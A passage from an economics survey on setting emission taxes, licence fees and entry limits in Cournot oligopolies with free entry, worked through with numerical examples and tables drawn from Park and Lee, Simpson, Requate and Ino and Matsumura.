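| Faster than output, μ = 1.2 | 104 | 140 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 23.5 |

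When demand is curved as well, the two influences combine. With constant unit cost, the free-entry formula becomes

t = d − m × (q/e) × [ε + n(μ − 1)]/S,

where

S = 1 + κ + (1 + ε)(μ − 1) + n(μ − 1)².

The term κ equals 1 − te''/P', where e'' is the rate at which the emissions added by the last unit change as the firm grows. If emissions are proportional to output, κ is 1, S is 2 and the formula reduces to the curvature rule. S has the same sign as the fall in total emissions when the tax rises, so it is normally positive. The tax then exceeds marginal damage when

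ε < n(1 − μ).

The number of firms multiplies the effect of μ. With five firms and μ = 0.8, the tax should exceed the harm for any ε below 1, which includes moderately convex demand. With μ = 1.2, the tax should exceed the harm only if demand is concave enough that ε is below −1. The unit-elastic industry from the previous section has five firms and ε = 2, so its tax should exceed the harm only if μ is below 0.6. A regulator that assumes proportional emissions and studies only the demand curve can therefore be wrong about whether the tax should be above or below the harm, even with an accurate estimate of curvature.

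The elasticity also affects whether entry is harmful. Suppose a firm's emissions are q²/10, so μ = 2, and demand is P = 100 − Q with no tax. Five firms would sell 13.3 units each and emit about 89 in total. Six would sell slightly more in total but emit only about 78, because each firm would produce less and emit less per unit. The usual argument against an extra entrant is that it duplicates a fixed cost, but here that cost has to be weighed against the reduction in harm.

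### When a higher tax raises total emissions

While the number of firms is fixed, a higher tax always lowers total emissions in this model, because every firm sells less. Once firms have had time to enter or leave, emissions can end up higher than before. This happens when S is negative, which requires both strongly curved demand and emissions that are far from proportional to output.

A tax can raise total emissions by concentrating output in larger, dirtier firms. In a market that starts with five firms, μ = 1.6 and very concave demand (ε = −9), a small tax that reduces total output by 1 per cent drives out enough firms that each remaining firm produces about 2.3 per cent more. Emissions per unit of output then rise by about 1.4 per cent, which more than offsets the fall in output, so total emissions rise by about 0.4 per cent.

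The other way a tax can raise emissions is by shifting production to more, smaller firms when smaller firms emit more per unit of output. With nine firms, μ = 0.5 and very convex demand (ε = 8), a tax that cuts total output by 1 per cent raises the price so much that the number of firms grows by about 1.3 per cent. Each firm's output falls by about 2.3 per cent, and total emissions rise by roughly 0.2 per cent.

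Neither case looks likely in practice. If there is no tax to begin with and unit cost is constant, the first case requires ε below about −7.3 in an industry of five firms, and the second requires at least three firms and ε above 3.9. The curved industries in the previous section had ε of −1 and 2. An existing tax changes κ and can make the second case somewhat easier to reach.

A regulator should still check the sign of S, because the formula for the best tax is unreliable where emissions rise with the tax. The formula finds the rate at which a small change does not affect welfare. If S is negative, that rate is likely to be worse than the rates near it. In the nine-firm example, as long as the tax is below the harm, each increase lowers welfare both by raising emissions that firms do not fully pay for and by making firms smaller.

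### Using prices when the technology is unknown

A regulator may not know which kind of abatement its firms use, or what μ is. It can still work out the direction of the adjustment from how prices and emissions respond in the long run. Under free entry profit is zero, so welfare is what buyers gain from their purchases, plus tax revenue, minus harm. If the tax rises by 1, buyers lose the rise in price on each of the Q units they buy. The treasury collects another E on existing emissions. Every unit by which emissions fall avoids d of harm and loses t of revenue. Setting the sum to zero gives

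t = d + (E − Q × dP/dt)/(−dE/dt).

In the fixed-outlay industry, E is 40, Q is 50 and the price rises by 0.675 for each 1 added to the tax. The numerator is 40 − (50 × 0.675) = 6.25, and dividing it by the fall in emissions of 1.165 gives the same 5.4 as before. In the filter industry, the price rises by 0.9 and the numerator is −5, so the tax should be 3.8 below the harm.

The pass-through test should compare the rise in price with E/Q, the average emissions per unit of output. The version in the previous section compared the price rise with 1, which is correct only when each unit of output produces one unit of emissions. Under that version, a price rise of 0.9 in the filter industry would imply that the tax should exceed the harm, when it should be less than the harm.

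This version doesn't depend on Cournot competition or on the form of abatement, because it relies only on the zero-profit condition. But it requires estimates of how both emissions and prices respond to the tax, including the effects of entry and exit. It also leaves out any harm that the taxed emissions do not measure.

### Harm that comes with each active firm

Some harm arises because a firm operates at all. Each new site may need a road through a forest, or carry some risk of an accident that depends little on its output. Let h be this harm per firm, in addition to the harm d per unit of output, and suppose the regulator can tax only output.

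With straight demand, firms break even at the same size whatever the tax. To remove one firm, the tax must reduce total output by q, the amount that one firm sells. Each unit of output given up therefore also avoids h/q of the harm that comes with firms, and the best tax is

t = d + h/q.

In the running example, q is 10. If h = 50, the tax should rise from 20 to 25, which reduces the number of firms from 5 to 4.5 and raises welfare from 1,000 to 1,012.5.

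That gain is small because a tax on output reduces the number of firms only indirectly. The regulator could instead keep the tax at 20 and charge each active firm 50, the harm it does by operating. Each firm would then have to cover 150 in fixed payments, so it would break even at about 12.2 units, and the industry would support 3.9 firms. This would remove more than twice as many firms as the higher tax did, while reducing output by 2.2 units instead of 5. Welfare would rise by 140, to about 1,140. About 55 of that gain would come from avoiding the harm done by the firms that leave, and the other 85 from reducing excess entry, which the charge would do even if h were zero.

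The case for a separate charge on each firm is older than these Cournot models. In *Effluent taxes, market structure, and the rate and direction of endogenous technological change*, Peretto (2006) summarises Carlton and Loury's argument that the government needs more than one instrument because damage depends on both how much each firm does and how many firms there are. Peretto also reports Daniel Spulber's 1985 objection that this argument fails if the number of firms has no effect of its own on damage. The objection holds for firms that take prices as given, but under Cournot competition a charge per firm can still raise welfare because entry is excessive.

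Whether h is large depends on the industry. Peretto suggests that the number of firms might matter because different products involve different pollutants, which may react with each other, and because the number of plants affects where pollution falls. In Peretto's model, where each firm makes its own product, the best policy includes a tax on entry if extra variety adds more to pollution than to the value buyers get, and a subsidy if it adds less.

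How well an output tax can stand in for a charge per firm depends on the curvature of demand. When emissions are proportional to output, the rule with both kinds of harm is

t = d − (ε/2)m + (1 − ε/2)h/q.

In the unit-elastic industry ε is 2, so the last term disappears and the best tax stays at 10 however large h is. Five firms operate there at any tax, so a tax on output can't reduce the harm that depends on the number of firms. A charge of 50 per firm would reduce that number to about four.

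## When firms differ, products differ or fixed costs are chosen

The analysis so far assumes that all firms in an industry have the same costs, sell the same product in a closed market and pay a fixed cost they cannot change. Few regulators will face such an industry. Dropping these assumptions one at a time changes the corrective tax, sometimes by more than demand curvature does.

### When one firm is cleaner than another

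If firms are identical, it makes no difference to society which of them produces the last unit. If they are not, a tax affects who produces as well as how much. Simpson worked out the consequences for two firms with constant unit costs and no entry. In the notation used here, his result is

t − d = P' × (q₁ × dq₁/dt + q₂ × dq₂/dt)/(dE/dt).

P' and dE/dt are both negative, so the tax should exceed the harm when the bracket is positive. The bracket weights each firm's change in output by the firm's size, because a larger firm has a wider margin and society gains more from its next unit. A higher tax always lowers total output, but the bracket can still be positive if the large firm expands while the small one shrinks.

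Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q. One firm has a unit cost of 20 and emits nothing. The other has a unit cost of 18, but each unit does 20 of harm and so costs society 38. The welfare figures in the table leave out fixed costs, which don't change.

| Tax | Clean firm's output | Dirty firm's output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 46.0 | 2,358 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 52.7 | 2,402 |
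| 30 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 56.0 | 2,408 |
| 42 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 2,400 |

The best tax is 30, which is 1.5 times the harm of 20. If the tax rose by 1 from there, the clean firm would sell a third of a unit more and the dirty firm two thirds of a unit less. Each unit is worth 56 to buyers. A clean unit costs 20, so the extra clean output would add 12 to welfare. A dirty unit costs society 38, so the lost dirty output would subtract 12, cancelling the gain. At a tax of 20, the gain from a small increase exceeds the loss, but raising the tax from 20 to 30 adds only about 6 to welfare.

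With linear demand, a clean firm must sell more than twice as much as its dirty rival before the tax should exceed the harm. If the larger firm emits a quarter as much per unit as the smaller one, the threshold rises to 3.5 times, and if it emits half as much or more, the tax should not exceed the harm however large the firm is. Lower production costs alone don't justify a tax above the harm. If both firms emit the same amount per unit, a tax cuts their outputs equally, and the best rate is the harm minus their average margin. The tax could then exceed the harm only if the inverse demand curve were concave enough for ε to be below −1. Simpson expected such cases to be exceptional.

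To spot one, a regulator can compare market shares with emissions per unit, or see whether the largest firm grew after past tax increases. Simpson suggests lobbying as another clue. In his two-firm model, at most one firm can profit from a higher tax, and a firm that supports an increase must expect a cost advantage from it. But the regulator shouldn't adopt the rate such a firm proposes. The clean firm in the example would like a tax of 42, which would close its rival and leave welfare slightly lower than the plain Pigouvian tax does.

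Free entry strengthens the case for a high tax if the entrants are the dirty firms. Suppose one established clean firm has a unit cost of 30, while any number of dirty firms can enter with a unit cost of 20 and a fixed cost of 100. Each dirty unit now does 10 of harm. With a tax of 10, the price is 40, the clean firm sells 10 units and five dirty firms sell 10 each. With a tax of 20, the price is 50, the clean firm sells 20 units, three dirty firms remain and welfare is 50 higher. The entrants made no profit, so no profit is lost when two of them leave, while the clean firm earns a margin on its extra sales. With linear demand, the best tax in this model is the harm per unit plus half the clean firm's margin, which here is 10 + 10 = 20.

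If the established firm emits as much per unit as the entrants, the best tax equals the harm, no matter how much lower its production costs are. If it emits more per unit, the tax should be below the harm. Gautier also finds that the tax should be below the harm in a model where foreign firms can enter freely and the established home firms pollute considerably more per unit. Firms in his model can treat their emissions, as in the filter example, so a higher tax encourages more entry, which strengthens the case for a lower tax.

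Simpson remarks that firms could eliminate their cost differences by investing, in which case a tax designed to favour the leader would no longer be justified.

### When rivals are abroad

A government can usually tax only the firms within its borders. If these firms cut output, foreign competitors sell more, and some of their pollution may drift across the border. Long and Soubeyran (1998), in *Pollution, Pigouvian Taxes, and Asymmetric International Oligopoly*, derived the home government's best tax for a fixed number of Cournot firms whose costs and emissions per unit may differ. In their model, the government can charge each home firm its own rate. Among firms with the same emissions per unit, smaller firms pay a higher rate because they are less efficient and the government wants them to produce less.

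Their rule is easier to follow with straight demand, a slope of −1, constant unit costs and the same emissions per unit everywhere. Let L be the share of any cut in home output that foreign firms replace, and φ the share of the harm from foreign output that falls on the home country. If home firms export everything they make, the rule becomes

t = d − φLd − q + (1 − L)Q_H,

where q is the output of one home firm and Q_H the output of all of them. The second term is the harm that comes back from abroad. The last two terms concern export profits. A government with only a few home firms wants them to take sales from foreigners, which favours a low tax. If it has many, they undercut one another in the export market, and a higher tax restrains them. If the good is sold at home instead, the last term becomes −(1 − L) times foreign output, because home buyers pay the higher price on imports too,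 and every adjustment then lowers the tax.

Suppose five home firms with a unit cost of 20 compete with three untaxed foreign firms with a unit cost of 30. They all sell in a third country, where P = 130 − Q, and marginal damage is 20. The three foreign firms replace three quarters of any cut in home output. If foreign pollution stays abroad, the best home tax is 21.5, slightly above marginal damage. If all of it reaches the home country, the best tax is 8. At the lower tax, home firms sell 60 units instead of 30, which reduces foreign sales from 52.5 units to 30.

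When foreign firms can enter and leave freely, they replace every unit that home firms stop producing. This is because the price must settle where a foreign firm breaks even, regardless of the home tax or the shape of demand. The home tax therefore avoids only (1 − φ)d of harm per unit replaced, which is zero if foreign harm reaches the home country in full.

In an example with linear demand and one foreign firm, Long and Soubeyran find that even when the government also sets the best tariff, the best emission tax is still below the textbook rate, which equals the harm. The result may reverse if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities. Lapan and Sikdar study price-setting firms in different countries that sell differentiated products, and find that a country's emission tax can exceed its domestic marginal damage. When a home firm raises its price, price-setting rivals usually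 raise theirs too, whereas Cournot rivals respond to a cut in the home firm's output by expanding their own.

A regulator needs to know how much foreign sales rose when costs went up for home firms alone. It also needs an estimate of φ, which is close to one for a pollutant that spreads around the world and close to zero for noise.

### When each firm has its own product

Excess entry is less likely when each entrant brings a new product. Mankiw and Whinston weigh the value of this variety against business stealing and find that there can be too few firms. Price-setting models also give mixed results. In *Price and Variety in the Spokes Model*, Chen and Riordan find that free entry can bring too many or too few varieties, and that for some buyer valuations an extra firm raises prices.

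Suppose each firm's price is 100 minus its own output minus γ times its rivals' total output. The products are identical when γ is 1 and become more distinct as γ falls. As in the running example, unit cost is 20, fixed cost is 100 and marginal damage is 20. A firm still breaks even at 10 units whatever the tax. Gautier (2014), in *Horizontal product differentiation and policy adjustment in the presence of abatement subsidies*, likewise finds that firm size doesn't respond to the tax when firms can't clean up.

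With identical products, that would make the best tax equal to the harm. But now each exit also removes a product. Let v be the benefit to buyers that disappears with it, beyond what they would get from buying the same quantity of the remaining products. To avoid one unit of harm, the tax has to remove 1/q of a firm, so

t = d − v/q.

This mirrors the rule for harm that comes with each active firm, which added h/q to the tax. In this demand system v is (1 − γ)q²/2. When γ = 0.5, v is 25 and the best tax is 17.5. A tax of 20 still achieves about 98 per cent of the possible gain.

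The discount is larger when products are more distinct and fixed costs are higher. With γ = 0.1 and a fixed cost of 400, each firm sells 20 units and the best tax is 11. At a tax of 20, eleven firms would operate, fewer than a planner would choose. In the earlier case with γ = 0.5, free entry brings in too many firms. The best tax is below the harm in both cases.

The tax can still be higher when products are more distinct, because marginal damage may also change. In Gautier's 2014 model, marginal damage rises with total emissions, and the government also subsidises cleanup. With free entry, the emission tax is below marginal damage but rises as products become more distinct, because output and emissions would otherwise grow. Fujiwara (2009), in *Environmental policies in a differentiated oligopoly revisited*, found that whether the best policy is a tax or a subsidy is highly sensitive to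 how distinct the products are and whether firms can enter.

A regulator can learn something about v from products that have been withdrawn. If nearly all their buyers moved to a rival at a similar price and seemed no worse off, v is small. If many stopped buying, or paid noticeably more for a substitute, the tax should be lower.

### When firms choose their fixed costs

Much of what a firm spends before it sells anything is its own decision. In Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz's 1980 model, each firm chooses how much to spend on research that lowers its unit cost, and free entry determines the number of firms. Concentration and research spending then have common causes, so a regulator can't take fixed costs as given and work out the number of firms from them.

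It might seem that a tax must now affect firm size, since it changes how much there is to gain from research. Suppose a firm spends x to bring its unit cost down to c(x), and still has to pay F whatever it does. It chooses x together with its output. Break-even and the best choice of x require

−P'q² = F + x and −c'(x)q = 1.

The second condition means that the last dollar spent on research saves exactly one dollar in production costs. With linear demand, P' is constant, and neither condition contains the tax. Together they determine output and research per firm, so a higher tax changes only the number of firms. The best tax therefore still equals the harm.

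For example, let unit cost be 27.2 − 1.2√x, where x is research spending, and let the unavoidable cost be 64. Each firm then spends 36 on research, which lowers its unit cost to 20. It breaks even at 10 units. With P = 100 − Q and a tax of 20, this is the running example, except that the firms have chosen 36 of their 100 in fixed costs.

When firms choose part of their fixed costs, the best tax is more sensitive to curvature. Suppose ε is −1 and each firm's margin is 10 at the best tax. If the whole fixed cost of 100 is given, the tax should exceed the harm by 5. If firms choose 36 of it in this way, the tax should exceed the harm by 7.8, because firms that grow also do more research and must then grow further to break even.

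Some spending doesn't lower costs at all. A firm may advertise to persuade customers that its product is better than a rival's identical one, and its rivals do the same. Each firm gains from its own campaign, but if all of them spend equally, nobody gains a customer and society has lost the money. This adds a term to the general free-entry formula:

n × z × (dx/dt)/(dE/dt).

Here z is the share of the private return on the last unit of spending that comes at rivals' expense. Since dE/dt is negative, the term raises the tax if a higher tax makes each remaining firm spend less on the contest, and lowers it if each spends more.

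When ε = −1, a higher tax makes firms larger, and larger firms spend more on winning customers. If firms spend all of the chosen 36 on persuasion instead of research, with the same private return, the tax should exceed the harm by 2.2 instead of 7.8. With linear demand, firm size and spending again don't depend on the tax, so the term disappears. The contest for customers is still wasteful, but the tax can't reduce how much each firm spends on it.

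An exception arises if each firm spends more on persuasion when it has more rivals. Suppose five firms in the straight-demand example each spend 40 on persuasion, and the return on this spending is proportional to 1 − 1/n, so it is smaller when there are fewer rivals to take customers from. A tax that drives out firms then reduces how much each remaining firm spends on persuasion, and the best tax is about 0.6 above the harm.

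John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* offers a way to recognise such industries. If spending attracts buyers, firms in a larger market may spend more instead of leaving room for more firms. A regulator can therefore compare large and small markets for the same product. If the large markets have about as many firms as the small ones, but each firm has a much bigger research or advertising budget, firms are probably choosing their fixed costs. The regulator still has to find out what the money buys, since research that lowers costs and advertising that takes customers can look alike in a firm's accounts but affect the tax differently.

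### When firms can't get their money back

Xu and Lee also calculate the effect of setting the tax after firms have entered instead of before. If raising public revenue has no side costs, waiting adds 1.5 private firms in their model and lowers welfare by half of one private firm's entry cost, however large that cost is. In the running example, waiting also lowered welfare by half of one firm's fixed cost, 50 out of 100.

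The state-owned firm in the model chooses its output to maximise welfare instead of profit. It produces more when public revenue is scarce, because its profit helps fund the government. The later tax becomes the higher one when each unit of revenue saves more than half a unit of side costs elsewhere. A regulator of purely private firms can rely on the general lesson about commitment, but shouldn't apply that threshold.

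Firms may also be unable to recover the fixed cost by leaving. The cost is then sunk, and a firm stays as long as its sales cover the costs it could still avoid. Suppose 60 of the 100 in the running example is a yearly cost that a firm avoids by closing, and the other 40 is sunk. Seven firms entered without a tax, and the regulator now introduces a tax of 20. If all seven stayed, each would earn 56 before fixed costs, less than the 60 it could avoid, so one closes. The remaining six earn about 73 each and stay, although that is too little to attract a new firm. If the tax had been in place from the start, only five firms would have entered.

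If the whole 100 is sunk, all seven firms stay. The rule for a fixed number of firms then applies, and the best tax is about 11.4 until the firms have to decide whether to replace their equipment. A regulator that sets this low rate must persuade future entrants that it won't apply to them, which may be difficult.

When the number of firms must be whole, a tiny tax increase can remove a firm that is just breaking even, but only if that firm hasn't yet committed its money. With a sunk cost of 40, the tax would have to rise above 33.5 to drive out one of five established firms. Setting the tax too low for a few years can therefore have a lasting effect. If the regulator suspended the tax of 20 for that long, two more firms would enter, and only one would leave when it restored the tax. If it instead raised the tax to 30 for the same period, all five firms would stay, and the industry would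 be unchanged once the tax returned to 20.

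## Choosing between one tax, a tax with a licence fee, and limits on entry

No single tax rate can correct harm, restricted output and excess entry at the same time. In the running example, the best tax, 20, leaves five firms selling a total of 50 units. A regulator that could give firms direct orders would choose to have fewer firms selling a total of 60 units.

Two instruments are enough when firms are identical and every unit of output does the same harm, because the only decisions that can go wrong are how much each firm sells and how many firms operate. The usual principle of one instrument for each failure, from which Park and Lee start, therefore slightly overstates the need. A tax can get output right, but the number of firms needs a second instrument. If firms can also clean up, a third becomes necessary, because a tax rate that gets output right will usually get abatement wrong.

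### Adding a licence fee to the tax

A licence fee is a lump sum that each active firm pays regardless of its output. Like the earlier charge for per-firm harm, it leaves fewer, larger firms in business. Once the fee controls entry, the tax can go back to correcting output.

Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas found that a licence fee combined with a tax below marginal damage can give higher welfare than a single tax above it. In the fixed-outlay industry, where each firm pays once to make all its output cleaner, marginal damage is about 14.6, and the best single tax is 20, which leaves five firms operating. With a tax of 10 and a licence fee of about 92, four firms operate, each sells about 13.5 units instead of 10, and welfare is about 1,605 instead of 1,465. Emissions rise from 40 to about 47 because firms sell more and abate less. This adds about 97 of harm, but society gains more than that from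 the extra output and from having one fewer firm's fixed costs to pay.

### Park and Lee's two-part tax

Park and Lee ask which combination of tax and fee would give the best possible outcome. Let C(q) be a firm's total cost, including its fixed cost, and let D' be marginal damage, which may rise with total output. A planner who could choose both output per firm and the number of firms would want

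P = C' + D' and Pq = C + D'q.

The first condition requires the last unit to be worth what it costs society, and the second requires the same of the last firm. Together they imply C' = C/q, which holds at the output where a firm's average cost is lowest.

Firms follow different conditions. Each expands until P + P'q = C' + t, and they enter until Pq = C + tq + S, where S is the licence fee. The two sets of conditions agree when

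t = D' + P'q and S = −P'q².

The tax follows the rule for a fixed number of firms, and the fee equals the firm's unit margin times its output. Adding the two payments gives

tq + S = D'q.

Each firm therefore pays marginal damage times its output in total, as it would under a plain Pigouvian tax if it sold the same amount. But its bill falls by less when it cuts output, so it has less reason to restrict sales.

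Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, each firm's cost is q²/2 + 50, and marginal damage is 20. A firm's average cost is lowest at 10 units, where it is 10. The price should equal this cost plus marginal damage, or 30, so seven firms should sell 70 units in total. The scheme sets t = 10 and S = 100. Each firm takes in 300 and pays 100 in production costs, 100 in tax and 100 for its licence. The tax and licence fee total 200, which equals the harm from the firm's 10 units at 20 each. Welfare is 2,450.

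The best tax without a fee is 20. It leads to about 11.9 firms selling 5.8 units each, and welfare is about 2,343. Total output is 68.5 units, close to the optimal 70. Adding the fee raises welfare by 107, nearly all of it because fewer, larger firms make the same goods, which lowers the average cost of a unit from 11.5 to 10.

If the regulator could use only one of the two in this example, a fee would do better than a tax. A fee of about 170 with no tax gives welfare of about 2,419. But if each unit did 40 of harm instead of 20, a tax would do better, with welfare of about 1,174 under the best tax alone and about 1,051 under the best fee alone. A fee alone also gives firms no reason to clean up.

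The licence fee has to go to the treasury. A compliance cost, such as an audit that a licensing regime might require of an AI developer, also deters entry, but it uses up resources. If each of the seven firms spent 100 on compliance instead of paying a fee of 100, the market outcome would be the same, but welfare would be 1,750, well below the level under the tax alone. The compliance work would have to prevent a good deal of harm to be worth its cost.

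### When there is no efficient size of firm

The scheme relies on average cost having a lowest point. In the running example unit cost is constant, so average cost keeps falling as a firm grows, and any quantity is cheapest to produce in a single firm. The table shows the tax and fee that would bring total output to the right level of 60 for different numbers of firms.

| Firms | Output per firm | Tax | Licence fee | Total payment per firm | Harm per firm | Welfare |
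|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 44 | 140 | 240 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 125 | 200 | 300 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 30 | −10 | 800 | 500 | 600 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 60 | −40 | 3,500 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,700 |

Each firm that leaves saves its fixed cost of 100 and takes nothing away from buyers, so welfare rises with each exit until one firm is left. The best outcome is a single firm that receives a subsidy of 40 per unit and pays 3,500 for the right to operate. The formula S = −P'q² would set the fee at 3,600, and the firm would stay out because it would lose 100. Firms here can't pay for all the harm they do, because at a price of 40 they earn 20 per unit above unit cost and need some of that to cover the fixed cost.

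With the subsidy in place, any fee between 1,500 and 3,500 admits one firm and keeps out a second. Still, few governments would subsidise a harmful product and create a monopoly to sell it. A regulator that refused to subsidise could limit the market to three firms with a fee of 300 and no tax. Welfare would be 1,500, which is 250 more than under the best tax alone, out of a possible gain of 450. But this policy leaves harmful output untaxed, which makes sense only if firms can't make each unit less harmful.

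### Misjudging demand or damage

To set the two-part tax, a regulator has to know how steep the demand curve is and, if marginal damage rises with output, how steeply it rises. Park and Lee work out what happens when the regulator gets these slopes wrong, assuming that both curves are straight lines and that firms make the same mistakes. Under these assumptions, each firm still produces at its lowest average cost, and the errors affect only how many firms enter.

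An error about the damage curve can cancel out an error about the demand curve. If the regulator thinks the damage curve is steeper than it is, the tax bill is too high and too few firms enter. If everyone thinks the demand curve is flatter than it is, buyers seem willing to absorb more output and too many firms enter. When the two slopes are wrong by the same amount, the right number of firms enters and no welfare is lost.

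In their numerical example, the demand curve has a slope of −0.7, marginal damage rises by 0.5 with each unit, and the best policy supports about 18 firms. They vary each slope by up to 0.05. Their formulas imply that a single error of that size reduces total welfare, which is 3,785, by between 6 and 7. The loss is larger when too many firms enter. The worst pair of errors lowers welfare by about 31, or less than 1 per cent.

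Modest errors do little damage to welfare, but they matter much more to the treasury and the firms. If everyone thinks demand is flatter than it is by 0.05, revenue rises by about 280, while the firms together lose about 340. If everyone thinks it is steeper by 0.05, fewer firms enter, and those that do earn about 290 more than they expected. Established firms would therefore like the regulator to believe that demand is steep, and environmental groups would like it to overestimate damage. The regulator may welcome a mistake that raises revenue, as slightly overstating damage does in this example. Where the damage curve is steeper than the demand curve, overstating damage reduces revenue. Estimates from any of these parties deserve some suspicion.

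The assumption that firms share the regulator's errors is a strong one, because firms probably know their own market better. Relaxing it changes the size of firms as well as their number, but the scheme still works well. In the seven-firm example, suppose the regulator thinks the demand curve is half as steep as it is, while firms know the true slope. The regulator sets a tax of 15 and a fee of 50. About 8.4 firms operate and welfare is about 2,435, so the mistaken policy still delivers 86 per cent of the welfare the fee could add. The loss is small because average cost changes little near its lowest point, so a firm that is somewhat too small wastes little.

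### Fixing the fee or fixing the number of licences

The regulator could issue seven licences and auction them instead of charging a fee. With a tax of 10, each licence would be worth 100 to its holder, so bidding would set the right fee. The regulator would not need to estimate the slope of demand, but it would need to know the right number of firms.

A licence fee and a fixed number of licences perform differently when the market changes. Suppose demand grows, so that P = 120 − Q. With the tax at 10 and the fee at 100, two more firms enter, the price stays at 30, and welfare is again as high as possible. If the regulator instead keeps the limit at seven licences, each firm grows beyond its efficient size, the price rises to about 34, and welfare is about 27 below its maximum. A limit is safer when the regulator is confident about how many firms there should be but unsure what they would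 pay to enter.

If the regulator gave the licences away, each of the seven holders would keep the 100. With only six licences, each holder would earn about 140, so firms already in the industry would have good reason to argue that six is the right number.

### Keep the tax simple, but what about entry?

A regulator that can't estimate these quantities may prefer a rule of thumb. In the published version of his survey, Requate advises a regulator of a Cournot industry with free entry to set the tax equal to marginal damage and encourage competition through tough antitrust law. The opposing view is that the regulator should set the same tax but reduce the number of firms.

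The case for fewer firms again rests on business stealing. A tax equal to marginal damage makes each firm pay for its harm, so the last entrant, which just breaks even, affects welfare only through the sales it takes from rivals. If it takes any, a small cut in the number of firms raises welfare. The regulator has to know marginal damage and whether entrants take sales from existing firms, but not demand curvature or the output elasticity of emissions. The argument holds even when small firms are cleaner than large ones, because the tax already accounts for the difference. It fails if each firm brings a distinct product or does harm that the tax doesn't cover.

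Rising marginal damage makes it more likely that entrants will take sales from existing firms. If the tax follows marginal damage, an entrant that raises total output also raises every firm's tax, so existing firms cut back further. Suppose marginal damage in the running example is 0.4 times total output, which gives 20 when five firms sell 50 units. Adding the fifth firm then cuts each rival's sales by 2.1 units, compared with 2 when marginal damage is constant.

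However, the argument shows which way policy should move but not how far. It also assumes that firms keep competing as before when there are fewer of them, and antitrust authorities worry that they won't. The next table keeps the tax at 20 in the running example and compares welfare under Cournot competition with welfare under a cartel.

| Firms allowed | Welfare under Cournot competition | Welfare under a cartel |
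|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | 850 |
| 4 | 1,328 | 950 |
| 3 | 1,388 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,150 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Cutting the number of firms from five to two gains 150 if the two still compete, and loses 100 if they collude. If five firms would certainly compete, the cut is worthwhile only when the chance that two would collude is below 60 per cent. For a cut to three firms, the chance that they would collude has to be below about 41 per cent. Cutting to one firm gains nothing.

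"More competition" can also mean either more firms or harder competition among existing ones. In this model, adding firms to an industry that already has too many would lower welfare, while making the existing firms compete harder would raise it and leave fewer of them. Suppose tougher enforcement halves the margin that a firm of any given size can earn. With free entry and a tax of 20, the industry would then have about 3.7 firms, each selling 14 units, and welfare would be about 1,400 instead of 1,250. If enforcement lapsed and firms formed a cartel, the profits would attract entry until there were nine firms, and welfare would be 450.

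On these numbers, preventing collusion matters more than adjusting the number of firms, and Requate's advice is sound if it means policing firms' conduct. Also limiting entry is reasonable if the regulator can monitor prices closely enough to notice a cartel. Otherwise it is risky, because the outcome depends on how the remaining firms behave.

### Limits on harm per unit

When firms can reduce their emissions intensity, a regulator can instead limit emissions per unit of output and charge nothing for the emissions that remain. This intensity standard pushes firms to abate without adding a tax to the price, which is an advantage if the price is already too high.

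To compare the two, suppose firms in the running example can cut emissions per unit from 1 to 1 − w by using a cleaner input that adds 50w² to the cost of each unit. A tax of 20 leads them to cut emissions per unit by a fifth. The standard in the table gives the same total emissions as the tax would with the same market structure.

| Policy | Welfare with three firms, fixed | Welfare with five firms, fixed | Welfare with free entry |
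|---|---|---|---|
| Emission tax of 20 | 1,502 | 1,369 | 1,352 |
| Intensity standard, same emissions | 1,553 | 1,367 | 1,210 |

With three established firms, the standard is better by about 51. Firms have to abate more than under the tax, at a higher cost per unit, but they sell about 56 units instead of 46.5. With five firms, margins are narrower and extra output brings less gain, so the two policies are about equal.

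With free entry, the result reverses and the tax does better than the standard. The standard lets firms emit up to the limit without paying, so it supports about 6.4 firms where the tax supports 5.2, and the extra output now brings extra fixed costs. The tax also does better under free entry when inverse demand is concave. But with unit-elastic demand, the number of firms stays the same under either policy, so the comparison for a fixed number still applies.

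Gautier's *Environmental Policy Design for the Olive Oil Sector* compares a tax with a standard of this kind and finds that the two give equal welfare when firms' pollution intensities differ enough.

A flat limit on each firm's total emissions has a similar weakness, even when firms are small and take prices as given, as in Spulber's (1985) *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*. If the regulator sets every firm's limit at the level that would be best for a firm of the right size, too many firms enter, each produces too little, and total pollution exceeds the optimum. To meet a target for the whole industry, the regulator has to set each firm's limit below that level. In Spulber's model, an emission tax and tradable permits both avoid this problem because a firm then pays for every unit it emits.

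### Taxing emissions above a target

Ino and Matsumura (2020), in *Optimality of Emission Pricing Policies Based on Emission Intensity Targets*, combine the two approaches. The government gives each firm a target θ for emissions per unit of output. A firm that produces q and emits e pays t(e − θq), so it pays tax at rate t on emissions above θq and receives money if it emits less.

Each extra unit of output now earns the firm an allowance worth tθ. The tax rate still determines how much the firm abates, while the allowance works as a subsidy to output. With a fixed number of firms, setting t = d and θ = m/d corrects the firms' abatement and output decisions, giving the best possible outcome for that number of firms. Ino and Matsumura also prove that no other tax rate can achieve this, because any other rate would give firms the wrong incentive to abate, whatever the targets.

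With five fixed firms in the last example, output should be 62 units, so each firm sells 12.4 and has a margin of 12.4. The target is therefore 12.4/20 = 0.62. Firms emit 0.18 more than this per unit and pay tax on the excess. Welfare is 1,422, about 53 more than with either the plain tax or the standard.

If firms differ in size, each needs its own target. A regulator can check the targets from market data without knowing each firm's abatement technology, because θ should equal the price divided by marginal damage, times the firm's market share, divided by the elasticity of demand. In the example this is (38/20) × 0.2/0.61, or about 0.62 again. However, the regulator has to give the largest firm the most generous target, which may be hard to defend in public.

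The scheme can also cost the government money. Ino and Matsumura find that revenue is most likely to be negative when abatement is cheap, the industry is very concentrated or the harm is small, and they suggest that cement, cars and electricity have a suitable number of firms. With three firms in the example above, the target would be 1.03 per unit. Firms emitting 0.8 per unit would all be below it, and the government would pay out about 289.

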